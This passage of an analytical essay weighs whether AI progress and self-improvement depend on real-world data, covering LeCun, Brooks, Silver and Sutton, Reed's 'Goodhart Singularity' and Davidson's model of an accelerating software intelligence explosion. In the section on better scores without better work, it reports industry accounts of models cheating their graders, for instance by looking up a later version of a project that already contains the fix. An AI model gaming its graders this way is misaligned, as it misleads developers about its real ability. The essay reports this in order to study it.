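Watching can sometimes reveal more. A film of the room might show that red always changes a moment before green. That would be a strong hint that red affects green, though a hidden timer that switched on red and then green would produce the same film. There are also some causes that nobody can manipulate. In a discussion of astronomy with Manyika, LeCun concedes that people, without ever moving a planet, built models that are "kind of causal" and predict the planets' motions well.

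But infants do more than watch. LeCun describes eight-month-olds in high chairs who throw their toys on the floor one after another and watch them fall. He thinks they are experimenting, and that they choose this experiment because they are still unsure of the outcome. A helium balloon fascinates infants of this age because it doesn't fall as other objects do. A system that could identify its uncertain predictions could choose its actions in the same way, and would learn more from each action than from another hour of someone else's video.

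### Other people's experiments

The obvious reply is that people have already done many of these experiments and written them down. The internet is full of repair guides, laboratory reports and debugging sessions. A reader could learn which lamp controls which from a single line in an electrician's notebook ("switched red on twenty times, green came on eighteen"). *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the results in a scientific paper are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads it.

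They also tested whether a system could learn how to experiment just by studying someone else's experiments. Their small artificial world had five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every round. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what it affected. Then it received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and took the best action. A network learned to imitate the expert from recordings in which D never affected E, directly or indirectly.

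The researchers then let the network act for itself in worlds where changing D was the best way, or part of the best way, to increase E. It ran the experiments, found the link and scored close to the maximum. Its choices were closer to the expert's strategy than to rules based on correlation. In a harder version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the five relevant ones, including in combinations it had never seen.

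Lampinen and colleagues got a similar result from a language model trained only to predict the next word. They gave it four written examples of a puzzle that involves experimenting to find out whether an object's colour, shape or texture earns a reward. The answer in the examples was always one of the same two features. The model could then solve a puzzle where the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

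This seriously challenges the view that a model trained on text must be stuck with correlations, but acting is still necessary. The network had learned how to find out whether D affects E, but it still had to change D to get the answer. When the researchers let it only observe during the test, it could no longer do the task. So a model can learn the method and any recorded causal fact from recordings, but it has to get new causal facts from the world. The artificial worlds were also tiny, and Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that practise for themselves to do better in general.

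Recordings of people's actions also often leave out the reasons for them. A film can show a cook taking a pan off the heat, but not the smell that prompted the cook to do it. A network that learns from the film may instead connect the action with the cooking time or the colour of the sauce.

### The kitten in the gondola

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on kittens that comes close to testing whether it is enough to watch the results of someone else's actions. They raised the kittens in the dark for their first weeks. After that, the kittens spent three hours a day in pairs in a drum with striped walls, and the rest of the day in the dark. One kitten in each pair wore a harness and could walk around. The other sat in a small gondola at the opposite end of a bar, and a linkage made the gondola copy the walking kitten's movements. Both saw much the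 same stripes go by, but only the walking kitten saw them move because of its own steps.

Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens could use their eyes to guide their movements. They checked whether each kitten put out its paws when lowered towards a table, blinked at an approaching object, and avoided the deep side of a glass plate laid over a drop. The kittens that had walked could do these things, while those from the gondola generally couldn't.

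This doesn't prove that perception requires action, though people often cite it as proof. The gondola kittens could see, but they had never had a chance to learn the connection between what they saw and what their own legs did. They may also have stopped paying attention to a view they couldn't influence. After about two days of running around in a lit room, they passed the tests too.

That recovery may be the most useful part for AI, because it fits the idea that a learner can do most of its learning by watching if it then gets some practice with its own body. V-JEPA 2, a model from LeCun's former team at Meta, was trained in this order, first on a large amount of video and then on a little robot data. But a kitten is born with a brain that evolution has shaped for walking, so a robot may need longer than two days.

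### What a capable agent must already know

LeCun assumes that language models have no world model of the kind he describes. A theorem from researchers at Google DeepMind gives some reason to doubt this, at least for systems that are good at reaching goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an agent that can see everything relevant in its environment and is given multi-step goals. They proved that if the agent achieves such goals reliably enough, one can infer from its choices how the environment responds to its actions.

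The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose an orchard robot may either twist off 100 apples with more than 80 clean breaks, or twist off 100 with 80 or fewer. If it goes for the first goal, it is acting as if a clean break is more likely than about 80%. The questioner raises the threshold until the robot switches, which might happen around 90. Richens and colleagues show that an estimate of this kind differs from the true probability P by at most

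$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate. If P is 0.9 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.13 for goals of 11 steps and 0.04 for goals of 101 steps. For goals of 101 steps, an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one still has an error of at most 0.06. An agent that optimizes only for the next step need not have a world model.

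The theorem contradicts Brooks's 1991 view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one. It also makes LeCun's remark about agentic systems hard to accept as it stands. If a language model reliably completes long programming jobs, something in it must encode what its commands will do to the files, even if nobody designed it to contain a world model.

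The theorem applies only to the environment in which the agent succeeds, so an agent that is skilled with files need not know anything about apples. It shows that the agent's choices contain information about that environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. The original proof also assumes that the environment is fixed and that the agent can observe all of it, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion still holds when the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

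The theorem also holds regardless of how the agent learned. In the researchers' experiment, the agent learned from recordings of random actions in a world with 20 states. So the result supports LeCun's claim that general competence requires a world model, but not the claim that a system has to build one through its own actions.

### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton make the case for acting in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Silver led the work on the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that learning from what people have written will give way to learning from what systems experience. *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) quotes the four changes they expect:

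- Agents will learn from long streams of experience, not short conversations.
- They will act on and observe their environment in many ways, beyond talking to people.
- Their rewards will come from what happens in the environment, not from people's judgements made in advance.
- They will plan and reason about their experience, and not only in human terms.

The change in rewards matters most here. If a model writes a recipe for apple pie, tuning on people's preferences rewards a recipe that looks good to judges. Silver and Sutton would want somebody to bake the pie and base the reward on whether the crust was soggy. Such a reward could correct even a mistake that all the judges share.

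Feedback from real results is also much slower than a judge's opinion. A judge can read a recipe in a minute, but a pie takes an hour to bake, and some of the results Silver and Sutton have in mind would take months.

Nothing on Silver and Sutton's list requires a physical body. A verifier that runs a program also gives a reward from the environment, and developers already train language models this way. Silver and Sutton are therefore partly describing what AI companies now do on computers, and partly proposing to extend it to settings where checking takes a lot of time or money. Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), a profile of him.

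### The missing sense of touch

Brooks co-founded iRobot, maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has built robots for decades. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he makes a narrower complaint that is easier to check. He argues that the data companies plan to use to teach human-shaped robots to use their hands doesn't record how hard people squeeze. The robot maker Figure wants to train on first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up.

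The companies hope to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where networks learned from huge amounts of data with little human guidance. Brooks replies that in those cases engineers had first made sure the network received the right signal. Speech recognition, for example, relies on sound-processing methods developed by telephone engineers, who had worked out how much of a voice they could remove before listeners stopped understanding it. Nobody has shown that video of hands captures enough information. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone, according to Fortune (2025), and a camera records none of what they detect.

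Some of the missing information may be visible on film. A fingertip goes pale when it presses hard, and a ripe pear dents. But a camera can't record the underside of a grip, and two cups that look the same can differ greatly in weight. A network trained on film would have to guess the force in such cases, and its errors would show up only when it dropped the cup.

Data can also be collected by having a person steer a robot by remote control. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the limits of this method. The operator can't feel force at the robot's wrists, has no useful sense of touch, and can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. The operator is also accurate only to within one to three centimetres. Folding towels still works, because the operator can see whether the grip has held and an error of a centimetre doesn't matter.

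Remote control therefore gives a rough test of Brooks's claim. If a person can do a job through a robot without feeling what it touches, the job doesn't require touch, and a network might learn it from cameras. Folding towels passes this test. Holson also proposes tasks that any eight-year-old can manage, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. If skilled operators can't do these through a robot that lacks touch, more recordings of the same kind are unlikely to help.

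Brooks goes further and calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect human-like robots to match people at manual work within decades. That doesn't follow from the argument about touch, since engineers could build better sensors and record what they measure. He also has a commercial interest, because his current company sells warehouse robots on wheels and competes with humanoid makers for investment. But his main point, that collecting more recordings without force data won't supply the missing information, doesn't depend on the forecast.

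## The case that self-improvement must wait for data from the world

Brooks worries about one missing signal, the force of a person's grip, but Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, thinks AI companies lack the right data for most of the economy. His paper *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) responds to a popular prediction that companies will soon automate AI research, and that the automated researchers will then build systems better than people at everything while working mostly inside the data centre. In the AI 2027 scenario, this takes about a year.

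Reed agrees that AI systems are starting to build their successors, and he thinks superintelligence is possible. He doubts that skill at AI research will quickly turn into skill at curing Alzheimer's disease or managing a large company. His argument has five steps:

1. Most skills come only with practice.
2. For most tasks, AI companies don't have the data that a model could practise on.
3. Better sample efficiency won't fix this, because in most cases the relevant data don't exist.
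4. Simulations and synthetic data won't fix it either.
5. In most fields outside coding, models will therefore get the data they need only by working in the real economy.

Reed expects that a system that skipped the last step would get higher and higher test scores without getting much better at the work. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

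### Learning one task at a time

The argument starts from the uneven abilities of current models. Reed notes that a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. If models were acquiring a single general ability, their skills should improve together. He thinks they are instead good at whatever they have had a chance to practise.

He also points to how companies produce the practice. Mechanize, which makes reinforcement learning tasks in software engineering, assigns one engineer to each task for about a week. The engineer finds something that current models get wrong and writes a grader, which combines ordinary software tests with a language model that follows a marking scheme. Most of the work goes into fixing the grader. For example, a task might ask a model to push its finished code to the main branch of a project. If the model pushes the code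 to its own copy of the project instead, a grader that checks only the original will score it zero, and training will penalize good work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks models also need huge numbers of expert demonstrations. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning, even when the skill is as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files.

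The demonstrations matter because trial and error can reinforce only what a model sometimes gets right. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 2%, then 64 attempts include at least one success 73% of the time. If p is one in 100,000, they do so less than 0.1% of the time. When every attempt fails, all get the same score, so the usual training methods have no differences to learn from. Demonstrations raise p until the model succeeds often enough to learn from practice. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and several wanted tasks that a model already passes at least 2 or 3% of the time.

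Experts can be hard to find. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he says that building tasks on defending models against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, takes people who are very good at such attacks, and there are "only so many" of them to hire. He also warns that builders who go too fast will "just produce slop". One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the real difficulty is managing them and checking their work. McIntyre and the founder could both be right, since some experts, such as accountants, are far more common than elite hackers.

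All this describes current methods, and it doesn't quite establish Reed's first step even for those. Mechanize looks for tasks that the best models fail, and advises new staff to make their first ideas ten times harder. The week each task takes may therefore reflect how hard it has become to find useful failures more than how little models learn from each one. Mechanize has also begun to automate parts of the work with AI. Reed acknowledges that the company seems to expect reinforcement learning to generalise widely once the range of tasks is broad enough, as text prediction did, but says he has seen no convincing evidence of this.

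Even without much generalisation, developers can buy a lot of practice for their models. Barber and Denain give a typical price of $200 to $2,000 per task, and cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would pay for half a million tasks.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubts that this could cover whole jobs. He describes a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that image classification was a textbook problem and that his field could easily train a model for it. Patel replies that other laboratories prepare their slides differently, and that her job includes a hundred other small judgements that change from day to day. A new colleague would learn them from a few corrections, without a training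 programme for each.

Patel also treats the spending as evidence of what AI companies believe. He argues that if they expected to have a learner like that colleague soon, they wouldn't bother to teach their models Excel in advance. But his later essay suggests a simpler motive. A company can spread the cost of teaching a common skill over billions of sessions, so the training can pay for itself even if a better learner is only a few years away.

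### Chess commentary and chess games

The internet contains plenty of writing about most jobs, but Reed thinks most of it describes the work or gives advice rather than recording the steps somebody took. He compares training a language model on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A commentator might write that White's bishop dominates the board and that Black castled too late, while a record of the game lists every move and the result. A network that learned to predict the commentary would learn how people talk about chess but get little practice at choosing a move.

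Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the product. A network that predicts the next line of a program is writing software, but predicting the next line of a president's biography doesn't teach it to win an election, at least not as directly.

Patel gives a similar example in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast. A student who has never played the saxophone tries it once and writes notes. The next beginner reads the notes before trying, adds more, and so on. Patel thinks AI systems are in much the same position when all they keep from one session to the next is a written file.

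The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that the missing records have to come from the world. Reed's example is Dominion, a card game in which players build their decks as they go. He says Claude's training has taught it to write well about Dominion but is badly suited to producing a player that wins. But a company wouldn't need to collect games from the public to build a strong player, because the rules fit in a computer program and a system could play against itself, as AlphaZero did. The argument applies only to tasks where nobody can write down the rules and the scoring so completely.

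For those tasks, Reed asks how good models would be at coding if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Even ten billion hours is a year's full-time work for about five million people. He thinks most jobs now lack data in the way coding would have without the internet, and that better sample efficiency can't help a company that has no relevant data.

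That is true of a learner limited to what the company already has. But an apprentice also arrives with no record of doing the job. Suppose current networks would need a million examples of a worker clearing a jammed packing machine, and a better learner would need a hundred. No training set contains either. Collecting a million might take years, while a single factory could perhaps record a hundred in a few months. The better learner would still need data from the factory, but much less of it.

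Reed expects even a well-organised effort to be slow. He described to Transformer a scenario in which every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wears a camera, narrates their work and answers the AI's questions. He suspects the first attempt would need months of recordings and would fail, and that researchers would then need more time to learn how to use the new kind of data. Enough delays like this could lengthen the process by several years. His estimate is a guess about organisations as well as about learning, and nobody has tried the experiment.

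### Better scores without better work

If the records don't exist, an AI system might try to make them up. Reed's first objection is that the system couldn't tell whether this was working. Suppose a system is testing whether its new training method produces better restaurant managers. It builds a simulated restaurant, but the simulated customers are more patient than real ones. The winning model gets a high score by cutting the waiting staff to save money. The system is unlikely to detect the error, because it based the customers on its own mistaken assumptions. Reed credits the blogger Scott Alexander with the conclusion that the only informative test would be to open a real restaurant.

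His evidence comes from coding, where automatic checks should work best. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems, and a model passes one if its fix gets through the project's tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of such projects reviewed fixes that had passed and would have rejected roughly half. METR, which evaluates AI systems, doesn't call this a fundamental limit, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback as a human programmer would.

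Reed takes the result to suggest that scores can rise without any increase in acceptable fixes, but a gap between the two isn't enough to show this. If a model's score rises from 40% to 60% and maintainers accept half of the passing fixes each time, the share of problems with an acceptable fix still rises from 20% to 30%.

The same applies when a system uses a test to choose between training methods. If half the variation in scores comes from real skill and half from quirks of the test, picking the top-scoring method will produce, on average, about half the improvement that its score suggests. This is inefficient, but the system still improves. Reed's conclusion would follow only if the quirks accounted for more and more of the gains until hardly any real improvement was left.

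This could happen if models improve at exploiting tests faster than people improve at writing them. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that models cheat their graders, for instance by looking up a later version of a project that already contains the fix. They also said that models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year, although preventing it remained a top concern. Engineers can usually read what a model did on a coding task and correct the grader, but in the restaurant case a system sealed in a data centre has no such outside check.

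### Choices people haven't made yet

Reed's second objection to simulation comes from economics, and he calls it more fundamental but more speculative. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner can't replace a market. As Reed reads them, the signal that a product is good comes from millions of people's choices and doesn't exist anywhere until people make those choices.

A survey can help a company find out how many people would pay $900 for a folding bicycle, but many people don't know what they would give up for one until they are standing in the shop. The answer also depends on whether a competitor cuts its price the week after the launch. Even a perfect record of the past would not contain either fact.

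Reed compares this with playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the plan is useless about five minutes into the game. He expects much the same to happen when an AI system that has improved itself in isolation enters the economy.

The argument works best for tasks where success depends on other people's decisions, such as selling a product, winning an election or negotiating a ceasefire. It doesn't apply in the same way to whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences but still takes a trial to discover.

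Human managers don't know what customers will choose either. To outperform them, an AI system would only have to guess better or adjust faster. Someone who had played hundreds of other strategy games would probably do better than Reed in their first game of Twilight Imperium, even if their opening plan failed too. The market argument is a good reason to think that no system could start with perfect plans, but a much weaker reason to think that it would learn slowly once it started.

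### Why self-driving cars took decades

Safety can also slow learning from the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through a feedback loop. Better driving software let companies put cars in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. AlphaZero's loop took hours, while the cars' took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limits how much a company can expand its driving from one round to the next.

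Suppose a company has 10 cars and wants 10,000, and each round of testing takes six months no matter how fast the company's computers are. If it can safely expand the fleet tenfold each round, it needs three rounds, or eighteen months. If it can only double the fleet, it needs ten rounds, or five years.

Safety can't explain the whole difference, since cameras, chips and neural networks also improved enormously over those two decades. A company that started today might need much less time. But part of the delay would remain even for a learner as efficient as a person, because learning to drive safely and proving it are different tasks. If a car has driven n miles without a fatal crash, the highest rate r that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is given by

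$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that its fatal crash rate is below one per 100 million miles, the company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take three years. Regulators could accept less direct evidence, such as the rate of minor crashes. They already license teenagers after a short test, but they can do so because examiners know a lot about how people drive, and nobody has that background knowledge about a new kind of AI system.

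Narayanan and Kapoor think other fields have their own versions of this delay. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so the feedback loop may have to run separately in each industry, or even in each company. Privacy rules limit what hospitals can share. Societies are also unlikely to allow rapid experiments on people to test new drugs or economic policies. In an interview with Asterisk, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan accepts that systems can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers writing rules for each one, but thinks they will often have to learn this in real settings.

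These are mainly limits on using AI in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems might improve AI methods very quickly, though they think automation is more likely to increase gradually. So the self-driving case is better evidence that robot surgeons would arrive slowly than that AI research would stall.

### What a better learner would change

Reed argues that automated researchers in an isolated data centre couldn't build a system that learns on the job at least as well as people do. Such a system wouldn't need to know how to run a restaurant before leaving the data centre, because it would learn in its first few weeks on the job. But Reed says nobody can design one without a varied set of real problems to test it on, which evolution had and the data centre would lack. Forethought disagrees, arguing that learning algorithms carry over to new fields much better than trained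 networks do.

Patel's position is closer to Forethought's than Reed's use of him suggests. He thinks billions of human-like learners that could pool what they learned would change the world very quickly. He considers robotics mainly a problem of algorithms, because people learn to operate today's robots by remote control with little training. Brooks would object that people can do only some jobs through a robot that has no sense of touch. Patel is less sure how soon such learners will arrive. In December 2025 he guessed that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years after the first partial versions, and he finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn will invent that kind of learning.

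If such a learner arrived, Patel's hundreds of experts per skill and Mechanize's week per task would matter much less, and the biologist's slides would stop being a problem. But customers would still have to make their choices, drug trials would still take years, and a self-driving company would still have to prove its cars were safe.

Little of Reed's case is about physical data. Designing a drone and finding a cure for Alzheimer's disease require physical tests, but raising money for a start-up, running for president and negotiating with a militia depend mainly on what people know and want. Many of the useful records would be emails, meetings and screen recordings, which an AI company could collect without robots. Some of these records already exist, but their owners won't share them. Reed thinks these owners have more bargaining power than they realise, particularly in Europe, with its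 long history of science and industry.

Reed also concedes in his footnotes that AI companies could recreate parts of the economy themselves, for example by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he thinks this would be slow and expensive. He adds Herbie Bradley's point that tasks may change as businesses adopt AI, so a factory built for training could become outdated.

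His most important concession is that coding is an exception, because Anthropic's engineers use its models every day and can see whether a new one helps. Much AI research seems to be an exception too, since the company can check whether a proposed change produces a better model. The essay's argument is therefore consistent with AI systems continuing to get better at AI research while they lag behind elsewhere.

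Reed also told Transformer that a lack of data would slow the automation of AI research. He listed skills such as judging which experiments are worth running, coordinating dozens of projects, operating huge computing clusters and manufacturing the chips. Apart from chip manufacturing, most of this work happens inside the AI companies, which can record it and test their models on it without waiting for the rest of the economy.

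## The case that data limits slow self-improvement but do not stop it

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, wrote its September 2026 essay on data shortages. His argument also depends on AI companies' access to their own research. If a model is weak at some part of AI research, the company can watch it fail, write better demonstrations and build practice tasks aimed at that weakness. Davidson tried hard to find a data shortage that would stop AI systems from improving themselves at an accelerating rate, but he found none convincing.

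### What each phase would lack

Davidson expects AI progress to go through three overlapping phases. In the first, companies keep scaling up their models until AI systems match people at AI research. In the second, a software intelligence explosion happens inside a data centre. In the third, AI systems spread through the economy and learn thousands of specific jobs.

He thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce companies' gains from scaling up. The text may also leave out some of the skills needed, because the internet contains plenty of code but few records of research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing. If training a model on one kind of task continues to help it only a little with others, companies may have to record their researchers' screens and build practice tasks for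 most parts of the job. Davidson and Reed mostly agree about this phase.

Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter during the explosion. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing and less data, so it doesn't need a growing supply of either. Finding such improvements may take more and more experiments, which could make computing hardware a limit, but a company can test a thousand training methods on the same data. Davidson expects problems with the data's quality and coverage instead, which he calls the human-quality ceiling and the paradigm tax.

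After the intelligence explosion, the AI companies' remaining shortage will be of data on most jobs outside AI research.

### The human-quality ceiling

The human-quality ceiling is roughly the quality of the best training data that a company could easily get from human experts or from things people have made. An expert's step-by-step recording of how to design an experiment is at the ceiling, and a skilled undergraduate's is below it. Davidson admits the concept is vague.

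So far, companies have improved their data towards this level by filtering out bad text and paying experts for good examples. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models that its AI can learn from. The bankers already had the skill, so the company only had to pay them to demonstrate it.

Once AI systems are better than the bankers, they have nobody to copy and must produce better data than any they trained on. One way is to let a model think for much longer. Suppose its quick answers to a design question are right 60% of the time, but its answers after a day of checking and comparing alternatives are right 80% of the time. The company can train the next model to give the better answers straight away, and that model can spend a day improving on those. This takes a lot of computing time, which the company didn't need when it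 could ask a banker.

AI systems can also practise on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. People already write tasks that they can mark but can't do themselves, so some training data is above the ceiling today. Davidson therefore expects improvement to become harder at the ceiling but not to stop. He also notes that data in many areas has been nearing the ceiling for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which he finds plausible, the ceiling's effect is probably small.

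### The paradigm tax

The paradigm tax is the shortage of training data that AI systems would face if they invented new methods. Current models learned a lot about the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it in different ways, rather than from the paper that introduced it. Davidson expects the first systems that match human researchers to depend heavily on this kind of material.

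If an AI system invents a replacement for the transformer, nobody will have written any tutorials about it. The company that built the system could add the system's own paper to the next model's training data, but one paper isn't much help because a model needs to see an idea in many contexts to learn it. The company would have to generate many explanations, worked examples and exercises, and models often learn less well from AI-written text than from text by people. So AI systems might match human researchers at using existing methods but fall behind them on methods the systems invented. The company could pay to generate the training material or avoid the new method, and either choice would slow its progress.

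Davidson expects this problem to be temporary, because it exists only while models need so much data to learn something new. Once a model can learn a method from a few papers, the company no longer needs the library. Forethought adds that AI systems should eventually be better than people at adopting new methods, because no human researcher has long experience with a new method and thousands of copies of a model could practise it at once.

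A reader of the essay's newsletter version raised a different difficulty. Researchers' taste has to keep up with a changing field, so an AI system may need to learn about as efficiently as people do before it can cause an intelligence explosion. Davidson partly anticipates this. He thinks people would keep doing the parts of the work that have little data, and that AI systems without human help could get by through constant checking and long periods of thinking. These systems would be slower on those parts but would make up the time elsewhere through speed and numbers. If the reader is right, the explosion would start later, but the paradigm tax would hardly matter by then.

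Davidson says he would be surprised if the ceiling and the tax together made the explosion take more than twice as long. He doesn't derive this judgement from a model or from data.

### Why a constant handicap leaves the acceleration intact

Davidson's argument depends more on the claim that these problems slow every stage by about the same factor. Suppose AI systems would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If both stages take 50% longer, they last six months and a month and a half, so the second is still only a quarter as long as the first.

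This assumes that progress would have accelerated without the handicap. Whether it would depends on a number called r, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, define as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work done so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much as 100 people. A doubling of software is any improvement as useful for research as running twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. If S is the level of software, I is cumulative effort, t is time and c is a constant, then in suitable units

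$$S = I^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = cS$$

In the second equation, better software does research faster. Each doubling of S takes more effort than the one before, because the easy discoveries are made first, but it also doubles the rate at which the systems supply that effort.

Suppose r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 6 months. To double S, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/1.2</sup>, or about 1.78, so every doubling takes 1.78 times as much effort as the previous one. Since the effort comes in twice as fast, it takes 1.78/2, or about 0.89 times as long. In general, if T<sub>n</sub> is the length of the nth doubling,

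$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

The next two doublings therefore take about 5.3 and 4.8 months. If r were 1, every doubling would take 6 months. If it were 0.8, the next two would take 7.1 and 8.5 months, and progress would slow.

Suppose that a lack of data makes everything take 50% longer. The three doublings then take 9, 8.0 and 7.1 months. The ratio between one doubling time and the next hasn't changed, so progress still accelerates. Davidson's conclusion therefore follows mathematically if the slowdown is constant.

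The equations can't hold forever, because with r at 1.2 they imply infinitely many doublings within about 55 months, or 82 months with the handicap. Davidson and colleagues expect r to eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, so any acceleration would be temporary.

Nobody knows whether r is above 1 today. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates for particular kinds of software that range from 0.8 for computer chess, through about 1.4 for image recognition, to 3.5 for automated problem solvers. For AI research in general, they cite a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that software improvements alone would produce accelerating progress at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

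Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* why estimates of r are so uncertain. Some estimates measure research effort by counting published papers in a field, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to computer vision research. Counting outside research would probably raise r, because that research has grown more slowly than work at the AI companies. But Ho and Whitfill also calculate that limited computing hardware could bring all their estimates below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this obstacle separately.

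### What if the handicap grows?

Davidson argues that the handicap stays constant. Once AI systems are above the human-quality ceiling, they can't draw on human experts for any further improvement. This makes each improvement harder, but gives no reason to think the added difficulty grows from one improvement to the next.

This is a good argument about the loss itself, but companies also have to replace what they lost, and the replacement could get more expensive at each level. Forethought doesn't calculate how much this would matter, so the following extension of the model is an original calculation. Suppose the handicap grows in proportion to S<sup>k</sup>, so that useful effort accumulates at the rate

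$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{cS}{S^{k}} = cS^{1-k}$$

The growth rate of software is then

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = rc\,S^{\,1-k-\frac{1}{r}}$$

This rises as S rises only if the exponent is positive, which means that

$$r(1-k) > 1$$

If r is 1.2, the condition fails once k exceeds 1 − 1/1.2, or about 0.17. Each doubling of software multiplies the data handicap by 2<sup>k</sup>, which is about 1.12 at that threshold. So progress stops accelerating if the handicap grows by more than about 12% with each doubling of software.

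The table gives the length of each doubling in months. In all three cases with a handicap, the first doubling takes 9 months.

| Handicap | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Constant at 50% | 9 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Gets 7% worse per doubling (k = 0.1) | 9 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| Gets 19% worse per doubling (k = 0.25) | 9 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 10.7 |

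How fast the handicap can grow before progress stops accelerating depends heavily on r. The handicap can grow by up to 41% per doubling if r is 2, but growth of 3.5% is enough to stop the acceleration if r is 1.05. At Davidson's central estimate of r, a small error could overturn the argument.

The handicap could grow if data became slower to collect as models improved. Today's models can learn from hour-long programming tasks that end with a score. Better models might learn something new only from research projects that last weeks, and later from ones that last months. A company can run more projects in parallel, but each one still takes as long. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Engineers have to find improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds, and adding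 more engineers can't fit this work into ten minutes.

A fixed wait for results would matter less than a growing one. If 2 of the 6 months in the first doubling are spent waiting and only the other 4 shrink, the next two doublings take about 5.6 and 5.2 months. Later doublings keep getting shorter, but none can take less than 2 months.

Past software progress may also have depended so much on human data that r itself will fall. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of this progress may have come from better data rather than better algorithms. Its author's rough best guess is that software improves tenfold a year, which would mean about a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Better data could help explain it, and so could new methods that help more when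 companies train larger models, but the author isn't sure that either accounts for the full gain.

Davidson accepts that data may account for a large part of the measured gains. Suppose half of an r of 1.2 comes from better data, and above the ceiling each doubling of effort improves data only half as much. Then r falls from 1.2 to 0.9 (0.6 + 0.3), and progress slows down. In the extended model, this is equivalent to a k of about 0.28. Ho and Whitfill likewise say they might consider an intelligence explosion less likely if most software progress turned out to come from data quality. They propose experiments to find out, since past papers changed algorithms and data at the same time.

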